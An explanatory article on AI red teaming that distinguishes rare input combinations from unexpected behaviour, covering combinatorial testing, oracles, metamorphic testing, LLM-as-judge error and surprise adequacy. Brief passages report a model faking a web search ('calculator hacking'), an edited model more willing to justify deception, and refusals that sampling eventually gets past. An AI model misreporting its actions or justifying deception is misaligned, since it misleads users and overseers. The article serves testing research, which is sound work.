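# Rare Input Combinations and Unexpected Behaviour as Separate Targets in AI Red Teaming

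## What rare inputs and unexpected behaviour are

Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which a system behaves badly, before others encounter them. The name comes from the military. By the 1960s, the US armed forces used "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union and "blue team" for the side that stood for the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now red-team their products too. They write test prompts by hand or use another model to generate them in bulk.

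There is less agreement on what a red team should look for. The 2023 US executive order on AI listed "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws to find, along with harmful outputs and misuse. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises and found aims ranging from national-security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general. Some testers on a time limit kept returning to whichever topic produced bad outputs most easily.

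People tend to conflate two aims of AI red teaming. One is to find inputs whose properties seldom occur together, such as a tax question in Welsh with a photographed receipt attached. The other is to find inputs that make the system do something nobody expected, even if the inputs look ordinary. The two searches overlap, but they need different information, and a team can finish one when it has barely started the other.

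### Factors and combinations

A factor is one property of an input that can take several values. For a chatbot the factors might be the language of the request, the task and the length of the conversation; for a car's camera, the weather, the angle of the sun and the amount of blur. A t-way combination is a choice of particular values for t factors at once. "Welsh and tax" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and "Welsh, tax and photograph" is a 3-way combination. (Terminology varies: Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, call a choice of values a "value-combination" and keep "t-way combination" for the set of factors.)

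The number of possible combinations grows quickly. With n factors of v values each, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ t-way combinations, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to pick t factors out of n. Ten factors with five values each give 1,125 pairs, 15,000 triples and nearly ten million complete inputs. Any test set of ordinary size will miss some of them.

Kuhn and colleagues give a small example with four two-valued factors and four tests. The labels below are invented to apply it to a chatbot.

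| Test | File attached | Not in English | Asks for code | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The tests include every individual value but only 19 of the 24 possible pairs, so a tester checking one factor at a time would miss the gaps. No test combines a file with a foreign language, a request for code, or a short conversation. The tests also lack foreign-language requests that don't ask for code, and English requests for code, which must be among the most common requests on many services.

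### Three things called rare

That last pair is absent from the tests and common in use. People call both conditions "rare", and they come apart easily.

A combination is infrequent in use if few real requests contain it. To know this, a tester needs traffic logs, or at least a good guess about them. A combination is absent from training or test data if the people who assembled the data left it out, and the tester needs the data to check. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on self-driving cars, lists common things that a training set can lack because of where and when somebody collected it: heavy parkas if the filming took place in summer, or high-visibility vests if the drivers avoided construction zones. Most combinatorial measures record only whether a combination is present. A later paper by Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) extends them to count how often it occurs,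 on the grounds that learned systems depend on how prevalent their training examples are.

An input is rare only relative to a reference set. An icy road is rare in Lisbon's traffic but routine in northern Finland's, even if the road and the car are identical. An input has "combinatorial rarity" when its factor values seldom or never occur together in a stated reference set, such as user traffic, training data or earlier tests.

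The remaining sense concerns outputs. A language model writes by drawing each word or word fragment at random from a list of weighted candidates, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that one sampled output shows a given behaviour:

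p(x) = P(B(o) = 1), for an output o sampled in response to x,

where B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Many of the queries they studied had small but non-zero values, below 1%. Some prompts that nearly always drew a refusal would, after enough repetitions, yield useful instructions for making something dangerous. Nothing about the prompt has to be unusual for this to happen.

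Two papers from 2026 study the two parts of this problem separately. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold one prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to some event, for events as rare as one in a billion. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the model always take its most probable next fragment, so that each prompt has one answer, and then draw prompts at random from a distribution they have specified. Their estimates changed substantially when they changed that distribution, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates for real use.

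A "one-in-a-million failure" could mean that one prompt in a million fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in a million samples. The total number of failures is the same, but the two cases call for different tests. In the first, a tester should try new prompts, while in the second, new prompts are no better than repeating an old one.

### Departures from an expectation

A departure is behaviour that differs from an expectation stated before the test. To call something a departure a tester needs an expectation and an oracle, which is the rule, person or model that decides whether the behaviour met it. No count of traffic or training data enters into this. That leaves four cases, here for the chat assistant of an imaginary railway company:

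| | Expected behaviour | Unexpected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Common input** | A passenger asks for the next train to the coast and gets the right time. | A passenger asks for a refund on a late train and gets a promise of double the fare, which no company rule allows. |
| **Rare input** | A passenger asks in Latin whether a harp may travel in the bicycle space and gets the correct answer. | A passenger asks in Latin about taking a harp on the replacement bus, and the assistant sells the harp a child ticket. |

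A search for rare inputs covers the bottom row. A search for departures covers the right-hand column. They share one cell.

All four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar input and right or wrong output occur in practice, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true label. The inputs that resemble the training data form a different set, and neither set contains the other. When the researchers doubled the brightness of test photographs, accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so the network still labelled most of the altered pictures correctly. One network also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, so a network can be wrong even on familiar inputs.

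They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no others, and measured the share of the network's errors it caught. When the unfamiliar images came from entirely new classes, which the network cannot classify correctly, the median share was still below 93%. It was lower when the images were altered or maliciously perturbed. The missed errors were all on familiar images. The share depends on how many unfamiliar images the experimenters mixed in, and the detector would presumably catch a smaller share in a service that receives mostly familiar inputs, since more of the errors would be on those inputs.

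A model's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is new to it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty and novelty are different quantities. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard novelty score, computed from the network's internal features, separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance (0.537, where 0.5 is chance). Training had not required any feature that tells a dog from a cat, so the network had not learned one.

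Engineers of self-driving cars draw much the same distinction between corner cases and edge cases. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) define a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway all at once. An edge case is a rare situation that needs special design attention. A corner case counts as an edge case only if the combination produces some new effect on the system. The paper also describes unexpected failures in conditions that seem ordinary, as when a light haze that no human driver would remark on makes the car's perception fail.

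### Why people merge the two targets

Rare input combinations matter partly because they can cause accidents. A slide in Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* is titled "Rare input combinations cause failures". NIST's *Autonomous Systems* attributes a fatal crash of a car in self-driving mode to "a very rare four-factor combination": a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) traces some famous software bugs to highly unusual combinations of conditions, and cites the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission, whose computer began resetting itself soon after landing.

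These cases are real, but all of them were identified by looking back from a failure. To learn whether rare combinations fail more often than common ones, researchers would also have to count the rare combinations that caused no failure, which crash reports leave out. The descriptions are also loose, and almost any event becomes rare if it is described in enough detail. Kuhn's slide counts two factors (white truck, bright sky) in what looks like the same crash for which NIST (2024) counts four.

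A failure can also depend on a combination that is not rare. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. This is an interaction failure, which appears when several factor values are combined but not when each is tested alone. An altitude setting of 0 metres would not be unusual, since many hospitals are at sea level.

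The other argument for merging the targets is that testers fix whatever breaks in the combinations they run, so the remaining faults must be in combinations they haven't run. Kuhn and colleagues therefore call missing combinations "likely triggers" of the errors that users later meet, and Kuhn's slides label the untested region "look for problems here".

For conventional software this is a good argument, provided that the program does the same thing every time it gets the same input, that the oracle would have noticed a fault, and that the list of factors includes whatever triggers the fault. The argument has some support in learned systems too. Kuhn describes two sets of satellite images, 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, in which a model had to spot aeroplanes. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images, while a model trained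 on the smaller northern set kept its performance on southern ones. He attributes this to coverage. About 12% of the pairs of image features in the northern set never occurred in the southern set, while 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. One pair of data sets is only suggestive, but it shows how absence from training data could predict trouble where the volume of data would not.

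The argument weakens when outputs are random. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1%, a tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong and marking the combination as tested. The argument also fails if the factor list is wrong. A team that never thought of haze as a factor can cover every combination on its list and still miss failures that haze causes. Nor is an untested combination necessarily likely to fail, because software often handles new combinations with the same machinery that handled the old ones. Elimination supports the claim that, after a round of testing and fixing, an untested combination deserves more suspicion than a tested one, other things being equal. It does not establish that most failures in use will come from rare inputs.

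Ordinary traffic also produces unexpected behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a ChatGPT model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This misbehaviour was new when it appeared, and it occurred about 35 times per 100,000 responses in the traffic sampled for one later model, GPT-5.4.

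Rare inputs still matter because the risks from many of them can add up. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary fleets, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. The first fleet faces 100 possible surprises, each arriving once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each one about ten times, so engineers could fix them all. The second faces 100,000 surprises, each arriving once per 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing those would hardly change the accident rate.

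Koopman's newer essay goes further in merging rare inputs with mistakes. It says that unless the equipment is defective, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has "by definition" met an edge case, something it was under-trained on. This is reasonable advice for engineers, since it stops companies from dismissing incidents as flukes. But if every mistake counts as evidence of a rare input, the claim that rare inputs cause mistakes can never turn out false, and testers can't use it to decide where to look.

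### Ten million requests

Rare input combinations and unexpected behaviour can be very different targets. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, and three factor values occur independently in 1%, 2% and 5% of them. All three occur together in 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00001 of requests, or about 100. If the system fails on 30% of those, the rare combination produces about 30 failures. An everyday type of request that makes up 5% of traffic and fails one time in a thousand produces about 500.

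| | Rare 3-way combination | Common request type |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in 10 million | 100 | 500,000 |
| Failure rate | 30% | 0.1% |
| Failures | 30 | 500 |

The common type produces almost seventeen times as many failures, but a red team would probably think the rare combination is the more serious problem. Testers who build the rare combination on purpose see a failure every three or four attempts, while testers who try the common type need about a thousand attempts per failure.

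As Yang and colleagues point out, finding an input that elicits a failure in red teaming does not by itself establish how often the failure occurs. The number of failures in use is N × P(input) × P(failure given the input), where N is the number of requests. A single successful attack shows that P(failure given the input) is above zero, but it does not show how likely the input is in use.

These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption, and real factors are rarely independent. Language is correlated with country, and country with topic. If every request with the 1% and 2% values also had the 5% value, the combination would occur 2,000 times instead of 100 and cause 600 failures, more than the common type causes. If two of the values can never occur together, the count is zero. A team that has logs should count the combination directly.

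Severity also affects which failures to fix first. If the 500 common failures are clumsy formatting and the 30 rare ones are wrong medicine doses, few people would start with the formatting. One simple approach is to multiply each count by a severity weight. The rare failures then rank first if each is weighted more than about 17 times as heavily as a common one; at 100 times, the totals are 3,000 against 500. The weights are a judgement, and people will set them differently. Severity can also vary within one kind of failure. Eshra and colleagues score responses on a scale, for instance by how many tokens (word fragments) a runaway answer contains, and estimate the probability that the score reaches a chosen threshold. A developer can then treat slightly overlong answers and very expensive ones as separate risks.

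Weighted counts are less helpful when a single failure would be intolerable. Koopman writes, "Risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems." Williams and colleagues note that a test of 1 million realistic conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens on average once in 10 million. The chance that the failure appears in the test at all is about 10%, while the chance that it happens at least once in 10 million real conversations is about 63%. It would come last on a list ordered by expected count, with one expected failure against the 30 and the 500.

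## Stating the expected behaviour before testing

To count failures, testers need a way to tell a failure from a success. It is easy to check a calculator's answer, but harder to judge a chatbot's four-paragraph response about a delayed train. It gets harder still when a program generates thousands of test inputs, because nobody has worked out the right response to each one.

### The oracle problem

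Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of determining what a program should output for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work in 1978. Researchers have since made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but these inputs do not come with expected outputs.

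*Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes a typical case, a medical web service in which each rule returns Pass, Fail, Warning or Not Applied. The testing tools could produce inputs that led to different results, but it was unclear which of the four results was correct for a randomly generated input.

Some failures are obvious without any stated expectation. A crash is nearly always a fault, and Barr and colleagues call a check for such obvious faults an implicit oracle. Chatbot failures are seldom this obvious. A reply that promises a passenger double the fare can be polite, grammatical and prompt, so testers need a stated expectation to recognise it as a failure.

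Barr and colleagues assess an oracle by comparing it with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, so an unsound oracle misses some unacceptable behaviour. It is complete if it accepts everything acceptable, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. Most oracles have both faults, and many are also partial, meaning that they give a verdict on only some inputs.

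*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that each system has one true oracle (a standard for judging whether its behaviour is correct), because expectations may differ from one engineer or user to another. A test plan should therefore record, before the test, whose expectation it uses. Once people have seen an output, they can easily persuade themselves that they expected it, or that nobody could have expected it.

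### Written rules and reference answers

The simplest way to state the expected behaviour is as a written rule, such as "the assistant never offers a refund larger than the fare". A person or a model reads each reply and decides whether it breaks the rule. Because the rule is about the reply, testers can apply it to inputs its writers didn't anticipate, including very rare combinations.

The judge will find only breaches of the rule against offering refunds, and so will not flag an assistant that sells a child ticket for a harp. Rules in ordinary language are also ambiguous. If the assistant offers a voucher worth twice the fare, one judge may count it as a refund and another may not. Testers can reduce such disagreements by settling a few borderline cases in writing before they start.

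A reference answer is more specific, such as "the next train to the coast leaves at 9.14". A program can often compare the reply with the reference answer, and it will detect a wrong time even if nobody wrote a rule about times. But somebody has to supply the answer for each input, so reference answers tend to be scarce for rare combinations. The comparison also doesn't check the rest of the reply, so it would miss an insult after the correct time.

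Reference answers cause false alarms when several answers are right. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of David Bowie and "Space Oddity", whose relation could be either "singer" or "author". If the answer key lists only one of these, the other counts as an error.

### Relations between inputs

In metamorphic testing, the tester states how the outputs for two or more related inputs should compare, without needing to know the right output for any of them. Barr and colleagues use the function eˣ as an example. Since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program's results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1. Similarly, the railway assistant should give the same train time whether or not the question contains a spelling mistake.

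The 2025 study collected 191 such relations from earlier research and tested 36 of them on three language models: GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. It ran about 561,000 test groups, each containing an original input and one or more altered versions. The models broke the relation in 18% of groups, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

The researchers had chosen data sets with known answers, so they could also check whether the model had answered the original input correctly. The approximate shares were:

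| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation held** | 53% | 27% |
| **Relation broken** | 11% | 10% |

When the original answer was wrong, the relation failed in only about 10 of every 37 groups. A model that gets a question wrong often gets the paraphrase wrong in the same way, so the relation still holds. In the 11% of groups where only the relation failed, the model probably answered the altered input incorrectly, and there was no reference answer to check it against. Checking the relation and comparing answers with a reference therefore find partly different departures from the expected behaviour.

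Many of the alarms were false, however. The researchers read more than 900 violations and judged 62% to be real. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports false-alarm rates between 0% and 70% depending on the task and the relation. The most common cause was a bad alteration. In one case, a step meant to add a spelling mistake changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Some relations also hold for one task but not another. For example, replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may properly raise its positivity score.

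Repeating a test does not remove these errors, since 46% of the false alarms from bad alterations recurred in all ten runs. A violation also does not show what caused it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failing test in ordinary software leads engineers to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a violation in a model may lie somewhere in its billions of parameters.

### Comparison with another model or version

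Differential testing gives the same input to two systems and looks for disagreement. With more than two systems, testers can take a vote and accept an output if enough of them agree. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, used images from DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which separately trained networks disagree. The networks in their driving test had all learned from the same data. Such networks may share some mistakes, and a comparison can't reveal a mistake that every system makes. When the systems do disagree, someone still has to work out which is wrong.

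The other system can be an earlier version of the one being tested. This works well if the developers meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. If they meant to change something, they need to list the intended changes first, or every improvement will look like a departure from the expected behaviour. The comparison will not reveal faults that both versions share.

A language model's wording varies from run to run, so comparing individual replies would produce many trivial differences. Testers need to look for patterns across many replies instead.

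### Finding side effects of a change

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that compares a model before and after a change, such as extra training, and writes descriptions of how the model's behaviour has shifted.

The researchers have both versions answer a bank of prompts grouped by topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 replies from each version and writes a short description of the difference. With so few replies, the description might reflect only chance, so the researchers test it on replies to prompts that GPT-5 has not seen.

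A cheaper model receives the description and one new reply, without being told which version wrote it. It scores how well the reply fits the original version, from 0 to 100. If the description is useful, replies from the original version should score higher. The researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random reply from the original version outscores a random reply from the changed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

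Each description gets 80 to 400 of these blind judgements, depending on the experiment. The researchers then apply a significance test, corrected for the number of descriptions, that aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted descriptions. GPT-5 writes its description after seeing some replies, but the description is still a prediction about the rest.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to answer in character, for instance as a Hindu or someone interested in wealth. They tried 36 characters, with four runs each, and looked for descriptions that identified the character from prompts on the other 35 topics. Every run produced at least one such description, and on average 65% of the topics produced one.

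One success in 35 is a lenient standard, and the results varied widely between characters. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up on only 10% of topics, perhaps because the model tended to avoid playing that character, while a wish to influence the world showed up on 88%. Another model was used to judge which descriptions matched. On a sample of 60, its judgments agreed with those of two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 77% of the time.

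The researchers then studied three real changes. The table shows how many descriptions passed the blind test, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (of 135) | Questions that invite misconceptions (of 15) | Sentences to complete (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 12.7 | 37.3 |
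| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 0.7 | 10 |

The model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 worked through problems step by step, as one would expect. It also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and put more emphasis on human supervision, which would have been harder to predict.

The edited model had stranger side effects. One of the ten edits changed a man's last place of residence to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model tended to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also became more likely to justify deception. Reading whole replies revealed these changes, but a standard test of how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" to personality statements showed an average change in probability of only about 0.015.

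Removing Harry Potter seemed to have almost no side effects on the first two sets of prompts. When the model had to complete sentences about people and other subjects, it left blanks or made factual errors more often, though the effect was mild. A team that tested only personality statements would have missed this effect.

Only some of the differences the method finds are unexpected. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, was a predictable result of training on reasoning, so to identify the surprises, developers still have to write down the intended effects before testing. A description can also pass the test without being true in every detail, since it only has to help tell the two versions apart. The results depend on the scoring model as well. With a Gemini model, the average number of accepted descriptions for the edited model fell from 29.3 to 14.

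The method is best suited to detecting broad changes in ordinary replies. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that are rare or appear only under attack.

### Rule violations and surprises

A prediction of what a model will do can differ from the rules for what it should do. Suppose testers are fairly sure that a model will explain how to forge a train ticket if someone asks politely. If it does, it breaks a rule but behaves as they predicted. A model might also do something nobody predicted without breaking any rule, such as answering every question about Crewe in rhyme.

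"Expected behaviour" can mean what a red team predicts the model will do or what the safety rules require it to do, and the team should record which one it means before testing. A team interested mainly in surprises might discard requests that ask outright for bad behaviour, while a team checking whether the safety rules hold would want to keep them.

To measure surprise, testers can write down the probability of each outcome before the run. A common measure is −log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. An outcome they thought 90% likely scores 0.15 bits, and one they gave a one-in-a-thousand chance scores about 10. The score does not measure harm, so refusing a dangerous request can score as high as complying with it. It also depends on the list of outcomes. If testers assign probabilities only to "complies" and "refuses", the score will not reflect other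 unexpected behaviour, such as answering in rhyme.

Predictions can also come from records of past behaviour. Barr and colleagues describe Daikon, a tool that runs a program many times and lists the properties that held in every run. Testers can then look for later runs that break one of these properties. However, a fault present from the start is recorded as expected behaviour. People are not very good at correcting the list either, and in one study they misclassified half of the incorrect properties Daikon had inferred.

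### Paying people to find confident mistakes

A classifier's confidence in its answer is another kind of recorded prediction. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost used it in *Beat the Machine* (2011) to look for "unknown unknowns", cases where a classifier is confident and wrong. They worked with two classifiers that helped advertisers avoid web pages containing hate speech or adult content.

Random checks are an impractical way to find hate speech that a classifier has missed. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier is 95% accurate on both hateful and harmless pages, a checker would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it had passed, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. Checkers can find errors faster by reading the pages that the classifier labelled with low confidence, but they would miss the errors it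 made with high confidence.

The researchers instead paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit pages that would fool the classifier. They earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled it, with higher rewards when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the rules right. At first, players had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, players mostly sent harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. Some sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about all of them. The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error, and trusted people checked the submissions.

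For comparison, other people inspected a sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels. The players had a higher success rate:

| | Errors among players' submissions | Errors in the comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | more than 25% | 16% |

In a quarter of the errors the players found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors in the comparison sample were near misses.

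Attenberg and colleagues then trained new models on the errors to see whether they had anything in common. A model trained on some of the errors the players found did well on the rest, which suggests that the classifier had systematic blind spots. It did poorly on errors from the comparison sample, so the two methods found different problems. The players may have caused some of the pattern, though, since anyone who discovered a trick that paid had a reason to reuse it.

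As with other red-teaming results, these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. The errors were surprising given the classifier's own score, but a player who submitted a page may well have expected the classifier to get it wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) later replaced the players with an algorithm that divides inputs into groups and focuses on those where confident errors are most common.

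### What surprise adequacy measures

Kim and colleagues treat an input as surprising if its activation trace is unlike those of the training examples. An activation trace is the list of numbers that a neural network's artificial neurons produce when the network processes an input. Their measure, called "surprise adequacy", therefore doesn't measure unexpected behaviour, although its name suggests that it does.

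One version estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one. If f(x) is that density, the surprise is −log f(x). The other version is for classifiers and uses distances:

DSA(x) = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the class the network chose, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. If b is 6, the surprise is 0.5 when a is 3 and 1.5 when a is 9.

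Neither formula includes the right answer or specifies what the network should do. Kim and colleagues call the density version a measure of "rareness". They point out that a picture of a traffic sign could score very high on a network that classifies animals and still be irrelevant to testing it. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) likewise treats the measure as a way to detect inputs that the training data represented poorly.

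So the score mostly measures how unusual an input is in the network's own representation. The same picture can get a different score in another layer, or after the developers retrain the network from a different random start. Weiss and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of layer changed performance at detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.99 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Unusual inputs tend to cause more errors. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy fell as Kim and colleagues added images with higher density-based surprise. But the relationship can reverse. They also tested adversarial images, which attackers alter slightly until a network misclassifies them. In one layer of the digit network, images from one type of attack produced less surprising activations than normal images did, and a detector based on the surprise score did worse than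 chance, at 0.38.

The opposite happened in Li and colleagues' experiment, where dogs were new to the network but produced familiar-looking features. Surprise adequacy can help testers decide which inputs to try, but they still need an oracle to determine whether the output was wrong.

### When the judge makes mistakes

An oracle can be wrong, and even small error rates matter when departures from expected behaviour are rare. A judge's sensitivity is the share of true departures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. If a team runs 10,000 tests containing 50 true departures, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would correctly flag 45 departures but also flag 199 acceptable outputs, so about 82% of its flags would be false.

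| | True departures | Acceptable outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| **Passed** | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| **Total** | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 98% of the outputs, but only 18% of its flags are real, because it wrongly flags 2% of the outputs that match the expected behaviour, and nearly all of them do. If half the tests had been departures, the same judge would have flagged 4,500 real ones and 100 false ones. A judge that works well for measuring a successful attack can therefore produce mostly false flags in a search for rare failures.

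The raw count also makes the system look nearly five times worse than it is, with an apparent departure rate of 2.44% instead of 0.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.005, or 50 departures in 10,000 tests. The formula estimates the number of departures but doesn't show which flags are real.

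The estimate is also very sensitive to errors in the specificity. With the same 244 flags, a specificity of 98.5% would imply about 106 departures, while 97.5% would give a negative number, which in practice means zero. Lee and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from examples that people have labelled. A team would need about 3,000 labelled examples of acceptable outputs to estimate a specificity near 98% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. Even then, the labels would come from people, who may disagree, as the raters in the side-effects study did on nearly a quarter of cases.

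A team that mainly wants examples of departures can save work by having people read only the 244 flagged outputs. If the readers make no mistakes, they will find the 45 real departures in that set. The other five are among the 9,756 outputs that the judge passed, or about one in 1,950. A random check of 300 of those outputs would have only about a 14% chance of finding any.

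## Covering rare combinations systematically

After a team has written down what it expects, it still has to choose which inputs to try. People writing prompts by hand tend to return to familiar combinations, and random generation can take a long time to reach the last unusual ones. In combinatorial testing, the team lists the factors and chooses a combination size, t. A program then produces a covering array, which is a small set of tests in which every t-way combination of factor values appears at least once.

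The four chatbot tests in the first example above left out 5 of the 24 possible pairs. Five tests are enough to include them all:

| Test | File attached | Not in English | Asks for code | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Each test includes six pairs, so five tests include 30, and only six of those are repeats.

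Covering every triple instead of every complete combination reduces the number of tests more as the number of factors grows. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), gives an array of 13 tests that covers every triple of ten two-valued factors, which have 1,024 complete combinations. With 34 such factors, 33 tests cover every triple, while the number of complete combinations is about 17 billion. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t factors grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ × log n. Adding a factor therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values or increasing t can require many more.

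### Factors, values and exclusions

Suppose the railway company's assistant has six factors:

| Factor | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 12 | refund, timetable, lost property |
| Language | 10 | English, Welsh, Polish |
| Attachment | 5 | none, photograph, voice note |
| Writing style | 4 | plain, formal, slang, misspelt |
| Conversation length | 3 | first message, fifth, thirtieth |
| Account | 3 | none, personal, business |

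These give 12 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 21,600 complete combinations.

Conversation length could be any whole number, and the tester has reduced the possibilities to three. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes the usual method, which is to divide a long range into classes and assume that the system handles every value in a class alike. The assumption can hide a failure. The medical device described earlier failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres, so a tester who picked 200 metres to represent "0 to 500" would have missed the fault. Treating values such as zero, empty and the maximum as separate classes helps avoid this problem.

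How a tester splits up the factors also determines what the array guarantees, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests that alter images and questions together. If the railway team merged language and writing style into a single factor with 40 values, covering all pairs would take at least 40 × 12 = 480 tests, compared with 120 for the separate factors. The larger set would include every triple of language, style and task. Two teams could therefore both report covering all pairs after doing very different amounts of testing.

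Some combinations cannot occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One rule forbids a particular browser on Linux with a local network, which removes 2 of the 36 complete combinations, and nine tests cover every pair that remains. The tester should enter such rules before the program builds the array, because deleting an impossible test afterwards would also delete the other combinations in it. One test of the railway assistant contains 15 pairs.

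Combinations that merely seem silly are worth keeping, because users can type almost anything into a chat window and this method is supposed to reach inputs like a Latin question about a harp. Testers can safely exclude a combination if the software makes it impossible, for example because the website has no upload button for people without an account.

Testers seldom know in advance which factors affect the system. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experimental way to find out. For each combination of features, researchers train a fresh model on data that lacks it, then compare the model's performance on test examples with and without that combination. In a set of satellite images of aircraft, hour of day, landscape type and image resolution affected both accuracy measures. Season affected one of them, and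 the camera's viewing angle affected neither. The method is hardly practical for a large language model, which costs far too much to retrain for every combination, so red teams mostly choose factors by judgement.

### Choosing t and building the array

The team now has to choose t. For the railway assistant, the choices are:

| Combination size | Number of combinations | Minimum number of tests |
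|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 533 | 120 |
| 3-way | 3,827 | 600 |
| 4-way | 14,562 | 2,400 |
| 5-way | 28,080 | 7,200 |
| 6-way | 21,600 | 21,600 |

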